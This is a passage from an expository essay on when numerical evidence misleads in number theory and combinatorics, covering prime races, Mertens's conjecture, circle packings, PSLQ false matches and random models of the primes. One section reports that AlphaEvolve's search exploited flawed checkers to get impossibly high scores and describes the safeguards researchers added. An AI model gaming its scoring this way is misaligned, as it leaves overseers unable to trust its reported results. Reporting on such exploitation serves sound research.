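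Alpöge's Lean proof of November 2026 settles the first assumption, including the general form for Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, who co-wrote the 1994 paper, checked the proof separately and describes his check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein and Sarnak needed only the Riemann hypothesis to show that π(x) exceeds li(x) on a positive share of the logarithmic scale, so that result is now a theorem.

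The figure of 2.6 in ten million still depends on linear independence, which *The centre of mass of the primes* (Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi, 2026) still listed as an assumption that same month. The main reason to believe in linear independence is that nobody knows why the zeros should satisfy a linear relation. Best and Trudgian added partial support in 2015 by showing that no such relation holds among 500 of the zeros with multipliers up to 4,976. Rubinstein and Sarnak also compared their predicted distribution with the primes between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ and found a good fit. That comparison supports the distribution in general, but it cannot test the extreme tail, because no failure lies anywhere near that range.

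In 1942 A. E. Ingham showed that if either of the other two conjectures, Pólya's or Mertens's, were true, the values γ would have to satisfy linear relations, so they could not be linearly independent. Anyone who thought such relations unlikely had reason to doubt Pólya's conjecture 16 years before it was disproved and Mertens's 43 years before, however many cases had held.

Other comparisons between sets of primes behave the same way, and some have failures that a computer can find. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1, and primes that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. The table lists the densities from Rubinstein and Sarnak and the first known exceptions.

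| Usual leader | Share of the log scale on which it trails | First known x at which it trails | log x there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder 3 on division by 4 | 0.0041 | 26,861 | 10.2 |
| Remainder 2 on division by 3 | 0.0010 | 608,981,813,029 | 27.1 |
| li(x) over π(x) | 0.00000026 | about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ | 728 |

Among the primes up to half a trillion, those that leave remainder 1 on division by 3 never outnumber those that leave remainder 2. On division by 4, primes with remainder 1 do sometimes outnumber those with remainder 3, but these exceptions seemed negligible. In 1962 Knapowski and Turán conjectured that the share of whole numbers at which remainder 1 leads shrinks to zero. Granville and Martin's figures up to 10¹¹ look compatible with this, since the share never exceeds 2.8% in any range they list. Rubinstein and Sarnak showed that the generalized Riemann hypothesis contradicts the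 conjecture, and that hypothesis has now been proved for the relevant L-functions.

### Locating a failure that no one can reach

Odlyzko and te Riele disproved Mertens's conjecture by computing waves instead of values of M(x). If the conjecture were true, M(x)/√x would equal a sum of waves whose heights and starting points can be calculated from the zeros of the zeta function. The heights add up to infinity. Odlyzko and te Riele had to find a y = log x at which many of the largest waves are close to their peaks.

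Odlyzko and te Riele turned this into a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Each grid point stands for a choice of y, and its distance from a target point measures how far the main waves are out of step. The search became feasible with a 1982 method for finding good lattice points, which they used to show that M(x)/√x goes below −1.009 and above 1.06. Hurst later used better hardware to extend these bounds to −1.837625 and 1.826054. Neither result identifies a specific x.

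János Pintz proved that a suitable y gives an upper bound on the first failure. With the 1985 data, the bound was e^(3.21 × 10⁶⁴). Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, lowered it to e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹) with a more thorough search of the lattice. They lined up 140 waves, obtained 17,406 candidates within a few hours on a single processor core, and found one at which a smoothed version of the sum reached −1.007. The new bound has about 8.5 billion billion digits, which is far too large for anyone to compute M(x) there by adding up values of μ.

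This result also contradicted a 2004 forecast by Kotnik and van de Lune. They extrapolated from computed values and suggested that the peaks of |M(x)|/√x grow like ½√(log log log x), which would put the first failure near e^(5.15 × 10²³). The exponent in Kim and Nguyen's bound is about 26,000 times smaller.

At the point that Kim and Nguyen found, the formula gives a height of about 0.97, close to the smoothed sum's size of about 1.007. Because log log log x grows so slowly, this 3% error in the height of a peak moved the predicted failure by a factor of thousands in log x. Kim and Nguyen conclude that their result weakens the case for the formula. Two other proposals replace the square root by the power 1 or the power 5/4 of log log log x, and the computed values are not enough to decide between them.

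### A hidden rule in circle packings

The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings failed in a different way. An Apollonian packing starts with three circles that all touch one another, plus the two circles that touch all three. Each gap is then filled with a circle that touches the three circles around it, and this is repeated without end. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for an outer circle that encloses the rest. If four circles that all touch one another have whole-number curvatures, so does every other circle in the packing. For example, the packing that starts with curvatures −3, 5, 8 and 8 also contains circles with curvatures 12, 21 and 45.

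Not every whole number can occur as a curvature. If the curvatures in a packing have no common factor, they leave only six or eight of the 24 possible remainders when divided by 24. The conjecture, which goes back to a 2003 paper by Graham, Lagarias and colleagues, was that such a packing misses only finitely many of the whole numbers with those remainders.

The evidence for the conjecture seemed good. Jean Bourgain and Alex Kontorovich proved in 2014 that almost all numbers with permitted remainders appear as curvatures in a packing. Larger curvatures also tend to occur more often within a packing, so beyond some point no permitted number should be missing. The same kind of reasoning made Baker confident of Goldbach's conjecture.

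Haag, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) showed in *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false* that many packings miss infinitely many curvatures that the rule about remainders allows. While working on another problem, they noticed that curvatures of the form 24m² never appear in the same packing as curvatures of the form 8n² (where 3 does not divide n), although the rule allows both. The cause is algebraic and affects only special families of numbers, such as squares.

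The packing that starts from −3, 5, 8 and 8 contains no square curvature at all. Take the circle of curvature 5. A square leaves remainder 0, 1 or 4 on division by 5. The neighbouring curvatures −3, 8 and 12 leave 2, 3 and 2, so none of them has the remainder of a square. Haag and colleagues proved that all the neighbours of a circle agree in this respect, if one ignores those that share a factor with its curvature. They could therefore give each circle a label, +1 or −1, and this one gets −1. (If the curvature is not prime, the label combines the results for its prime factors.)

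Quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem, relates whether a leaves the same remainder as a square when divided by b to whether b does when divided by a. In this packing, it implies that two touching circles have the same label if their curvatures share no prime factor. Chains of such pairs connect any two circles in the packing, so every circle has the label −1. But a circle with a square curvature would have the label +1, because every prime factor of a square occurs an even number of times. So no circle has a square curvature, and infinitely many permitted numbers, including 36, 144 and 324, are missing.

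These exceptions include numbers as small as 36, but they were hard to recognize because the conjecture allowed finitely many gaps, and packings have plenty of gaps among small numbers for other reasons. This packing has 676 of these other gaps up to 10¹⁰, the largest at 3,122,880. Beyond that point, every gap in the computed range is either a square or a number of the form 6n². These two families have about 37,000 permitted members up to 10¹⁰, among 2.5 billion permitted numbers. The proportion of permitted numbers that are missing therefore falls towards zero, as the conjecture predicted, but someone who looked at which numbers were missing could have spotted the squares.

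Haag and colleagues found that the obstruction affects all but two of the types into which they sort these packings. *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings* (2025) shows that the conjecture also fails for other arrangements. Kontorovich has proved the corresponding conjecture for Soddy sphere packings, a three-dimensional analogue.

### On what scale would a failure show?

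These cases suggest judging a long verified range by how far it moves the function of n that controls whether the conjecture fails. In the wave examples, that function is log x. Extending a check from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ multiplies the number of cases by ten but adds only 2.3 to log x, or about five cycles of the slowest wave. The extra cases are mostly near-copies of one another, so they add little independent evidence.

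The heights of the rare peaks grow even more slowly. Littlewood's theorem guarantees swings in π(x) − li(x) of at least a constant times (√x/log x) · log log log x. The triple logarithm rises only from 1.28 at x = 10¹⁶ to 1.37 at x = 10²². The next table shows, on two scales, how far the direct checks had got towards the nearest failures now known or guaranteed.

| Claim | Checked up to | A failure exists by | Fraction of the way in log x | Fraction of the way in log log x |
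|---|---|---|---|---|
| li(x) exceeds π(x) | 1.39 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| \|M(x)\| is below √x | 10¹⁶ | e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.08 |

We can fill in the fourth column only because we know roughly where the failures are, but the choice of scale did not depend on that knowledge. Riemann's 1859 formula has terms that oscillate in log x, so a mathematician could have said long before any computer check that checking up to 10¹⁷ would not go far on that scale. By this standard, q was close to 1 for both claims. A logarithmic scale does not always put the failure beyond the reach of computation, since Pólya's conjecture failed at log x ≈ 20.6.

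The numerical evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is stronger, because the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes tends to grow with the number itself rather than with its logarithm. If that trend continues, the margin of safety at 4 × 10¹⁸ is very large.

The circle packings weaken this reassurance, because larger curvatures also tended to occur more often in them. A growing average is little evidence about a sparse family that follows its own rule. The scale test should therefore also cover how many members of such a family fall in the verified range, and whether anyone has examined them separately.

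Haag and colleagues have proposed a replacement conjecture, that only finitely many gaps remain after removing the families they identified. They tested 42 packings up to limits between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², each more than ten times the largest unexplained gap found. For the packing that starts from −20, 36, 49 and 49, the last unexplained gap is at 55,912,619,880 and the check runs to 10¹². More than 700,000 squares lie between those two numbers, so another missing family of squares would almost certainly have shown up. The computation could hardly have detected a missing family as sparse as the sixteenth powers, because only one of them, 5¹⁶, lies in that range, though nobody has any reason to expect such a family.

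## Numerical coincidences and patterns found by machine search

The long checks in the last section each tested one fixed statement. Computers can also try a huge number of formulas or constructions and keep the ones that fit. A fit found this way is weaker evidence than the same fit for a formula written down beforehand, because a few of the many wrong candidates will fit by luck. For formulas that relate constants, we can calculate how many lucky fits to expect.

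### Searching for relations between constants

An integer relation among n numbers is a set of n integers, not all 0, such that multiplying each number by its integer and adding the results gives 0. For example, the golden ratio φ ≈ 1.618 satisfies φ² − φ − 1 = 0, so φ², φ and 1 have a relation with coefficients 1, −1 and −1. PSLQ, an algorithm that Ferguson and Bailey introduced in 1992, finds such relations from decimal values. In 1995 a PSLQ search found a new formula for π, which has since been proved. The formula can be used to compute the base-16 digits of π from any position onwards without computing the earlier ones.

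PSLQ repeatedly replaces the numbers it is given with whole-number combinations of them, which tend to get smaller. When it finds a relation, one combination suddenly drops to about the size of the rounding error, as *Approximate expressions for mathematical constants from PSLQ algorithm* (2009) describes. But a combination can also be that small by chance.

Suppose we look for a relation among five unrelated constants, each about 1 in size, with integer coefficients of up to four digits. Each coefficient can take 19,999 values, from −9,999 to 9,999, so there are about 3.2 × 10²¹ combinations, or 1.6 × 10²¹ if we count a relation and its negative once. If the resulting sums are distributed as if at random, about 3 in 100,000 of these combinations, or 4.8 × 10¹⁶, give a sum in an interval of length 1 around zero.

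If we know the constants to 20 digits, coefficients of up to 10,000 magnify the rounding errors and leave each sum uncertain by about 10⁻¹⁶. Any combination within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero will therefore look like an exact relation. We should expect about ten false matches (4.8 × 10¹⁶ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁶), and each further digit of precision divides that number by ten.

| Digits known | False matches expected from one set of five constants | False matches expected from a million sets |
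|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 26 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 |

By the usual rule, detecting a relation among n constants with d-digit coefficients requires at least nd digits of precision, which is 20 here. *Parallel Integer Relation Detection* reports that PSLQ programs usually need about 15% more to work reliably, or 23 digits in the example. That is enough for a single search, but someone who tries a million sets of constants needs six more digits for the same protection against chance matches. A reader who sees only the best match cannot tell how many sets were tried.

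*The Ramanujan Library* (2024), which automates such searches, rates each match by its "return on investment". This is the number of bits of precision divided by the number of bits needed to write the coefficients and their signs. A ratio near 1 means the match is most likely false.

The rule of thumb can also give too few digits. *The PSLQ Algorithm for Empirical Data* (2017) describes a relation among 50 numbers, with coefficients as large as 966,420,105, for which the rule gives 450 digits. PSLQ failed at that precision and found the relation only with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁴⁸⁷. For some constants, a theorem guarantees that a combination is either exactly 0 or larger than a known amount, and a precise enough calculation then proves the relation. Without such a guarantee, nobody knows a general way to determine in finitely many steps whether the combination is exactly 0.

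### Formulas that are almost exact for a reason

The calculation above assumes that wrong formulas miss by random amounts. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, collected formulas that do not. They printed twelve series and invited readers to separate the true from the false. Five are exact. The other seven are wrong, although each is correct to at least 30 digits. One of the seven is

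⌊tanh π⌋/10 + ⌊2 tanh π⌋/10² + ⌊3 tanh π⌋/10³ + … = 1/81

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The two sides agree to 267 digits.

Cook (2021) works out where the formula fails in *Close but no cigar*. The number tanh π is about 0.9963, so n tanh π is slightly less than n and at first rounds down to n − 1. If every term rounded down this way, the series would equal 1/81 exactly. But the gap between n and n tanh π grows by about 0.0037 with each term and passes 1 at n = 269, where 269 tanh π rounds down to 267 instead of 268.

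All 267 digits therefore follow from one fact, that tanh π is very close to 1. The random calculation assumes that each digit of a false formula has an independent one-in-ten chance of matching, but here the digits depend on one another. Another false series gives π to more than 42 billion digits. It adds up the areas of rectangles of width 1/100,000 under the curve e^(−x²) and squares the total. The exact area under the curve is √π, and the errors of the rectangles almost completely cancel for this curve.

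Borwein and Borwein derived these examples from theory, so the examples show that such near misses exist but not how often a search would find one. *Dubious Identities* (Bradshaw and Vignat, 2023) adds five more to the collection.

The first seven integrals in a family named after David and Jonathan Borwein all equal π/2. The first is the integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity. Each later one multiplies the integrand by another factor, first sin(x/3)/(x/3), then sin(x/5)/(x/5), and so on through the odd numbers. The eighth integral, which adds the factor sin(x/15)/(x/15), is less than π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

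A Fourier transform turns this into a question about averages. The starting graph has height 1 between −1 and 1 and height 0 elsewhere. The factor sin(x/3)/(x/3) replaces the height at each point with the average height within 1/3 of that point, the next factor does the same with 1/5, and so on. The integral equals π/2 times the final height at 0. The first averaging leaves the graph at height 1 only between −2/3 and 2/3, and the second shortens that interval by another 1/5 at each end. The height at 0 stays exactly 1 as long as the amounts removed from each end add up to less than 1. The sum 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13 is about 0.955, and adding 1/15 brings it to about 1.022.

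The same mechanism explains an integral that agrees with π/8 to about 42 digits. Its integrand is cos(2x) multiplied by cos(x), cos(x/2), cos(x/3) and so on, and an identity turns this into an infinite version of the product above. The integral now depends on the height at an edge of the original graph. Averaging keeps that height at exactly ½ until it reaches the opposite edge, 2 units away, which happens when the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … first exceeds 2, at the term 1/113. By then the opposite edge has so little influence that the integral differs from π/8 by about 7 × 10⁻⁴³.

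### A pattern in the geometry of knots

Machine learning can also find patterns that hold only approximately. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by geometric quantities, such as the volume of the space around the knot in a suitable geometry, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* began with the hypothesis that the two kinds of quantity had an undiscovered connection.

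A machine-learning model identified a geometric quantity that varied with a knot's signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) used it to define the "natural slope". The surface of a tube around the knot unrolls into a parallelogram, and the slope measures how far that parallelogram is from a rectangle. The slope turned out to be close to twice the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has signature −8 and slope −18.6.

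The first conjecture was that the difference between the slope and twice the signature is bounded in terms of the volume alone. It fitted large datasets, including knots with up to 16 crossings and random knots with 10 to 80. Davies and colleagues then refuted it by twisting three strands of a knot together many times. Each full twist changes the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by about 8, so the difference keeps growing while the volume stays bounded.

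One full twist of three strands takes six crossings, so a diagram with 16 crossings has room for only two full twists. Larger random knots have room for more, but most of their crossings are unlikely to come from twisting the same three strands. The datasets, though large, therefore contained few of the highly twisted knots that mattered.

The counterexamples also suggested a correction. Heavy twisting creates very short loops in the space around the knot, which make a quantity called the injectivity radius small. Davies and colleagues proved that the difference is less than a constant times the volume divided by the cube of this radius. Their estimate that the constant could be as low as 0.3 still rests on numerical evidence, since the largest value they found was 0.234. That value came from a specially constructed class of knots, which is a better test than random ones.

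### Searches that exploit a weak checker

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical constructions by evolving computer programs. A language model writes variations on existing programs, a checker scores what each one produces, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. This process favours any program that scores well, including one that exploits an error in the checker. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and observed such exploitation, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

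In their first experiment, they looked for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the overlaps by numerical integration. The search always ended with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. They now recommend allowing only bounded step functions with fixed step widths, which had worked well on several related problems.

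Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain when it has a given share of all possible connections. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve search for 100 networks, plotted each as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under the lines. The resulting area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is known from a theorem. The true curve bulges upwards between its corners, so a straight line between two points on it passes below it, and AlphaEvolve had placed the points where the lines cut off the most area. The team then replaced the lines with a provable bound, based on how fast the minimum number of triangles can rise as connections are added, and the search converged to the correct curve.

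In both cases a known theorem exposed the error. On an open problem, researchers could mistake a false score for a new record if it violated no known bound. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) also describes apparently perfect AlphaEvolve scores that came from weak tests or a fault in the scoring.

Other safeguards were specific to the problem. When the task was to make cylinders touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues required every contact to lie inside a cube of side 100, to rule out solutions that exploited numerical errors by using nearly parallel cylinders. For some problems they wrote a slower checker that used exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applied a similar check to an upper bound, since superseded, on how fast the work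 of multiplying large matrices grows. After the search, the paper converted the solution to fractions and replaced each logarithm with a fraction, rounded in the direction that could not make the bound look better than it was.

Even a correct checker tests only the cases it receives. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. One program was optimal on all of those grids but inconsistent on other sizes.

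A second example concerns sets of N numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime, that have few different sums and few different products. The standard construction gives about N^(3/2) different sums and products. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement was real at that size but would not last as N grows, because the relevant correction depends on log log N, which changes very slowly. Computed values were also a poor guide to long-run behavior in the case of Mertens's conjecture.

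Some of the patterns led to proofs. AlphaEvolve found a construction for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, that worked in three dimensions for many primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the construction's size, and the team compared it with computed sizes. A third system, AlphaProof, produced a formal proof in Lean. AlphaEvolve's numerical results also contradicted what the team had believed about an inequality for polynomials. The team proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

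### The bunkbed conjecture

A search that finds nothing can mislead too. The bunkbed conjecture, which Kasteleyn proposed in 1985, begins with two identical copies of a network, one above the other like bunk beds. Vertical posts join some points to their copies. We then delete each connection within the two levels independently with the same probability, but keep all the posts. The conjecture says that for any two points A and B on the lower level, A is at least as likely to remain connected to B as to the copy of B on the upper level. This seems obvious, since reaching the upper level requires a post.

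Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2024), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, first looked for a counterexample by computer. They checked every connected network with at most 8 points and found none. They then used a neural network to generate networks of 20 and 30 points, and estimated the two probabilities for each from 4,000 random trials. Over 2,000 rounds, the difference between the probabilities shrank below 0.01, about the size of the sampling error, but it always had the sign that the conjecture predicts. They stopped after six runs with similar results.

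The disproof came from theory. *The bunkbed conjecture is not robust to generalisation* (2024), by Lawrence Hollom, had shown that the conjecture is false if connections can join three points at once. Hollom's example has ten points and six such connections, and the two probabilities are 12/64 and 13/64, so a person can check it by hand. Gladkov and colleagues replaced each three-way connection with a network of ordinary connections that behaves almost identically. The resulting network has 7,222 points and violates the conjecture by less than 10⁻⁴³³¹.

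A smaller version of the counterexample has 82 points and violates the conjecture by about 10⁻⁴⁷. The error in a random simulation shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting this violation would take on the order of 10⁹⁴ trials. The search had almost no chance of finding such a counterexample, so its failure was weak evidence for the conjecture. Gladkov and colleagues add that a simulation could not have proved even a violation that was easier to detect. In a network with 100 connections, nobody could examine all 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, so a simulation could only show that a violation was very likely.

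Before the final disproof, Hollom had also pointed out that much of the intuition for the conjecture applies to the generalized versions, which are false, so that intuition was weak evidence for the original.

### How many machine-made conjectures survive

Programs have proposed conjectures about networks for forty years, starting with Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti. *AutoGraphForge* (2026) notes that many of these conjectures became theorems and that people or computers refuted others. To estimate how likely a new one is to be true, we would need to know what fraction of the earlier ones were true, which requires counting the failures as well as the successes.

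*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) cites an earlier study that generated 792 conjectures, of which about 420 were distinct. Tests found counterexamples to all but 40 of the distinct ones. A few of the conjectures were already known results.

A conjecture can survive the tests and still be false. If the tests caught every false conjecture, all 40 survivors are true. If only 20 of the 420 distinct conjectures are true and the tests missed 5% of the 400 false ones, half of the survivors are false. The survival rate is the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to rely on the survivors must also find out how often the tests miss a false conjecture, for example by running them on conjectures already known to be false.

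Counterexamples are easier to trust, because a reader can check one without knowing how many failed attempts came before it. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 that its author found with OpenAI's GPT Pro models over 12 months, and supplies code to verify them. A list of successes is still weak evidence of how often the method works on typical conjectures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this selection effect by testing language models on randomly sampled conjectures.

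## Arguments that treat numbers as random

Baker was confident in Goldbach's conjecture because larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways. A random model of the primes gives a reason to expect this trend to continue. Some predictions from random models have been very accurate, but the models fail when the real object has structure they leave out.

### Cramér's model and Goldbach's conjecture

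In the 1930s Harald Cramér proposed treating each whole number n above 2 as prime with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. This probability matches the known density of primes. Near one million, log n is about 13.8, and about one number in 14 is prime.

For Goldbach's conjecture, the model can be used to estimate how many pairs of primes add up to 1,000. In the model, two numbers a and b are both prime with probability 1/(log a · log b). Adding up these probabilities for the pairs from 2 + 998 to 500 + 500 gives an estimate of about 15 pairs, but the true number is 28.

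The model's estimate is too low mainly because it ignores whether numbers are even or odd. If a is odd, then 1,000 − a is odd too, which makes it more likely that both are prime. The same reasoning applies to every prime p. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of p with probability (1 − 1/p)². For two numbers that add up to N, the probability is 1 − 1/p if p divides N, because then either both are multiples of p or neither is. Otherwise it is 1 − 2/p. The standard correction, due to G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the true probability to the independent one for every prime. For N = 1,000, these ratios multiply to 1.76, which raises the estimate to 27.

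The correction matters even more for odd N. An odd N is a sum of two primes only when N − 2 is prime, because one of the two primes must be 2. The uncorrected model wrongly predicts that every large odd number is a sum of two primes.

For a large even N, the corrected estimate is at least about 0.66 N/(log N)². At the end of the verified range, 4 × 10¹⁸, this is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ pairs of primes. If the pairs of numbers that sum to N behave independently, the probability that none consists of two primes is about e^(−1.4 × 10¹⁵). Adding these probabilities for all larger even numbers gives an expected number of exceptions of roughly 10^(−6 × 10¹⁴), a decimal point followed by about 600 trillion zeros.

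That figure assumes that the model is right, so it is not the probability that Goldbach's conjecture is false. The chance that the model misses something important is far larger. In the circle packings, the average number of appearances also grew, but an algebraic rule excluded all the squares.

Under the model, the expected number of exceptions above 10,000 is below 10⁻³⁰, so the checks beyond that point are useful mainly as a test of the model.

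The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture, with a proof checked in Lean. The weaker form says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. An earlier proof covered only sufficiently large numbers and assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

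### Sums of powers

Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fourth power is never the sum of three positive fourth powers, but a count that treats numbers as random suggests that such sums exist. There are about D⁴ ways to choose positive whole numbers a, b, c and d up to D, and the size of a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ − d⁴ is at most a few times D⁴. If its value is a random whole number within that range, each choice gives 0 with probability around 1/D⁴. Each doubling of D should therefore add about the same number of solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, so the total should grow like log D. Counting reorderings of a, b and c as one solution and ignoring any rules about remainders, the expected total is about 0.1 log D, or 1.4 solutions with d up to a million.

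In 1988 Noam Elkies found a solution:

2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴

Roger Frye then found the smallest solution, which has d = 422,481. The only solutions with d up to a million are Frye's and its double, so the estimate was about right.

For x³ + y³ = z³, there are about D³ choices of x, y and z, and the difference between the two sides has size about D³, so the expected number of solutions should again grow like log D. The estimate is about 0.3 log D, which gives about four solutions with z up to a million. Fermat's Last Theorem shows that there are none. A search up to a million would hardly have exposed the error, since a random process that produces four solutions on average produces none about 2% of the time.

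The model treats each choice of x, y and z as a separate draw, but the solutions of this equation depend on one another. Dividing by z³ turns the equation into X³ + Y³ = 1, where X and Y are fractions. This equation defines an elliptic curve, and a line through two points with fractional coordinates, or a tangent at one of them, generally meets the curve again at another such point.

The related equation x³ + y³ = 9z³ has infinitely many solutions. One is 1³ + 2³ = 9 × 1³, which corresponds to the point (1, 2) on the curve X³ + Y³ = 9. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (−17/7, 20/7), which gives 20³ + (−17)³ = 9 × 7³, and repeating the construction keeps producing new solutions. The same construction produces no new points on X³ + Y³ = 1, where the only rational points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Random counting predicts that the number of solutions grows logarithmically for both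 equations, because they have the same degree and the same number of unknowns.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a heuristic argument for Fermat's Last Theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published in 1971. There are about D³ ways to choose positive integers x, y and z up to D, and the difference xⁿ + yⁿ − zⁿ is typically about Dⁿ in size. If we treat these differences as random, the expected number of solutions to xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ stays finite however far one searches when n is greater than 3.

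### Where the model of the primes breaks down

Cramér's model also predicts how many primes lie in short intervals. For example, an interval from x to x + (log x)³ should contain close to (log x)² primes once x is large. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that infinitely many such intervals contain more primes than predicted, and infinitely many contain fewer, by at least a fixed percentage in each case. The same holds for any other fixed power above 1 in place of the cube.

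Maier arranged numbers in a table, using the product P of all primes up to some limit. Each row is a run of consecutive numbers that starts just after a multiple of P, so all the numbers in a column leave the same remainder on division by P. If that remainder shares a factor with P, the column contains essentially no primes. The other columns each contain about the same number of primes, so the total depends on how many of these columns there are. For some row lengths this count is a fixed percentage above average, and then some rows must have too many primes. For other lengths it is below average.

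Andrew Granville repaired Cramér's model by removing the multiples of small primes before choosing at random from the remaining numbers. This changes some predictions, such as the size of the largest gaps between primes near x. Cramér's model puts them at about (log x)², while Granville's version suggests that some exceed this by at least 12%.

Random models can also show that two plausible conjectures conflict. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that any pattern of primes, such as p, p + 2 and p + 6, occurs infinitely often unless divisibility rules it out. (The pattern p, p + 2, p + 4 occurs only once, because one of the three is always a multiple of 3.) The corrected random model supports the conjecture. Hardy and Littlewood also conjectured that no run of y consecutive numbers beyond the start contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to y.

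In 1973 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures contradict each other. Later searches found a pattern that could fit 447 primes into 3,159 consecutive numbers, although there are only 446 primes up to 3,159. If the first conjecture is true, this pattern occurs infinitely often and the second is false. Under the model, the pattern should first occur between about 10¹⁷⁴ and 10¹¹⁹⁸, so no table of primes could have revealed the problem. Most number theorists now reject the second conjecture.

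### The Cohen–Lenstra predictions

Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in number systems that include the square root of a negative number. With √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians call these systems imaginary quadratic fields and measure the failure with a finite group called the class group. Its size, the class number, is 1 exactly when factorization is unique.

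In the early 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra noticed that 3 divided the class number about 43% of the time and 5 divided it 23.5% of the time, where a naive guess would be a third and 20%. Much of the evidence came from Duncan Buell's 1976 computation of about a million class groups. Ellenberg (2026), in *Recent Progress Around Cohen–Lenstra Heuristics*, notes that a laptop can now repeat the computation in 16 seconds.

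Cohen and Lenstra explained these figures by treating the class group as random. For a prime such as 3, they considered only the part of the group whose size is a power of 3. They gave each possible group G a probability proportional to 1/|Aut G|, where |Aut G| is the number of symmetries of G, meaning ways to rearrange its elements without changing how they combine. This weighting is natural because, if one labels n elements and writes out all possible multiplication tables, a group G of size n appears in n!/|Aut G| of them, so groups with more symmetries appear less often.

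| Part of the class group belonging to 3 | Symmetries | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One element only | 1 | 0.560 |
| Cyclic with 3 elements | 2 | 0.280 |
| Cyclic with 9 elements | 6 | 0.093 |
| Two copies of the cyclic group with 3 elements | 48 | 0.012 |
| All other groups | 18 or more | 0.055 |

The probability that 3 does not divide the class number equals the infinite product (1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/27)…, which is about 0.56, so 3 divides the class number in the other 44% of cases. The same calculation with 5 in place of 3 gives a 24% chance that 5 divides the class number.

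The agreement with 43% and 23.5% is not an independent test, because those figures prompted the model. But the formula has no adjustable constants, and it makes many other predictions. For example, it predicts that the p-torsion, the elements that give the identity when combined with themselves p times, has an average size of exactly 2 for every odd prime p. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved this for p = 3 in 1971.

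The original rule failed in several places:

- For p = 2 it is badly wrong. Each prime factor of the number under the square root tends to enlarge the 2-torsion, so its average size grows without limit. The prediction works after replacing the group with its subgroup of squares, and Alexander Smith has proved this version.
- For square roots of positive numbers, Cohen and Lenstra themselves saw that the weights did not fit the data. They divided by the size of G as well, which corresponds to taking a random group and setting one random element equal to the identity.
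- In 2008 Gunter Malle computed class groups over a starting field that contains the complex cube roots of 1, and the results for p = 3 did not fit. Such roots tend to impose extra relations on the class group, so it no longer behaves like a random group without further structure. Sawin and Wood published a general correction in 2023.
- For some more complicated fields, the answer depends on the order of counting. If one lists them by discriminant, the usual measure of a field's size, a positive share can contain the same smaller field, whose peculiarities then distort the average. Counting by the product of certain primes attached to each field avoids the known counterexamples.

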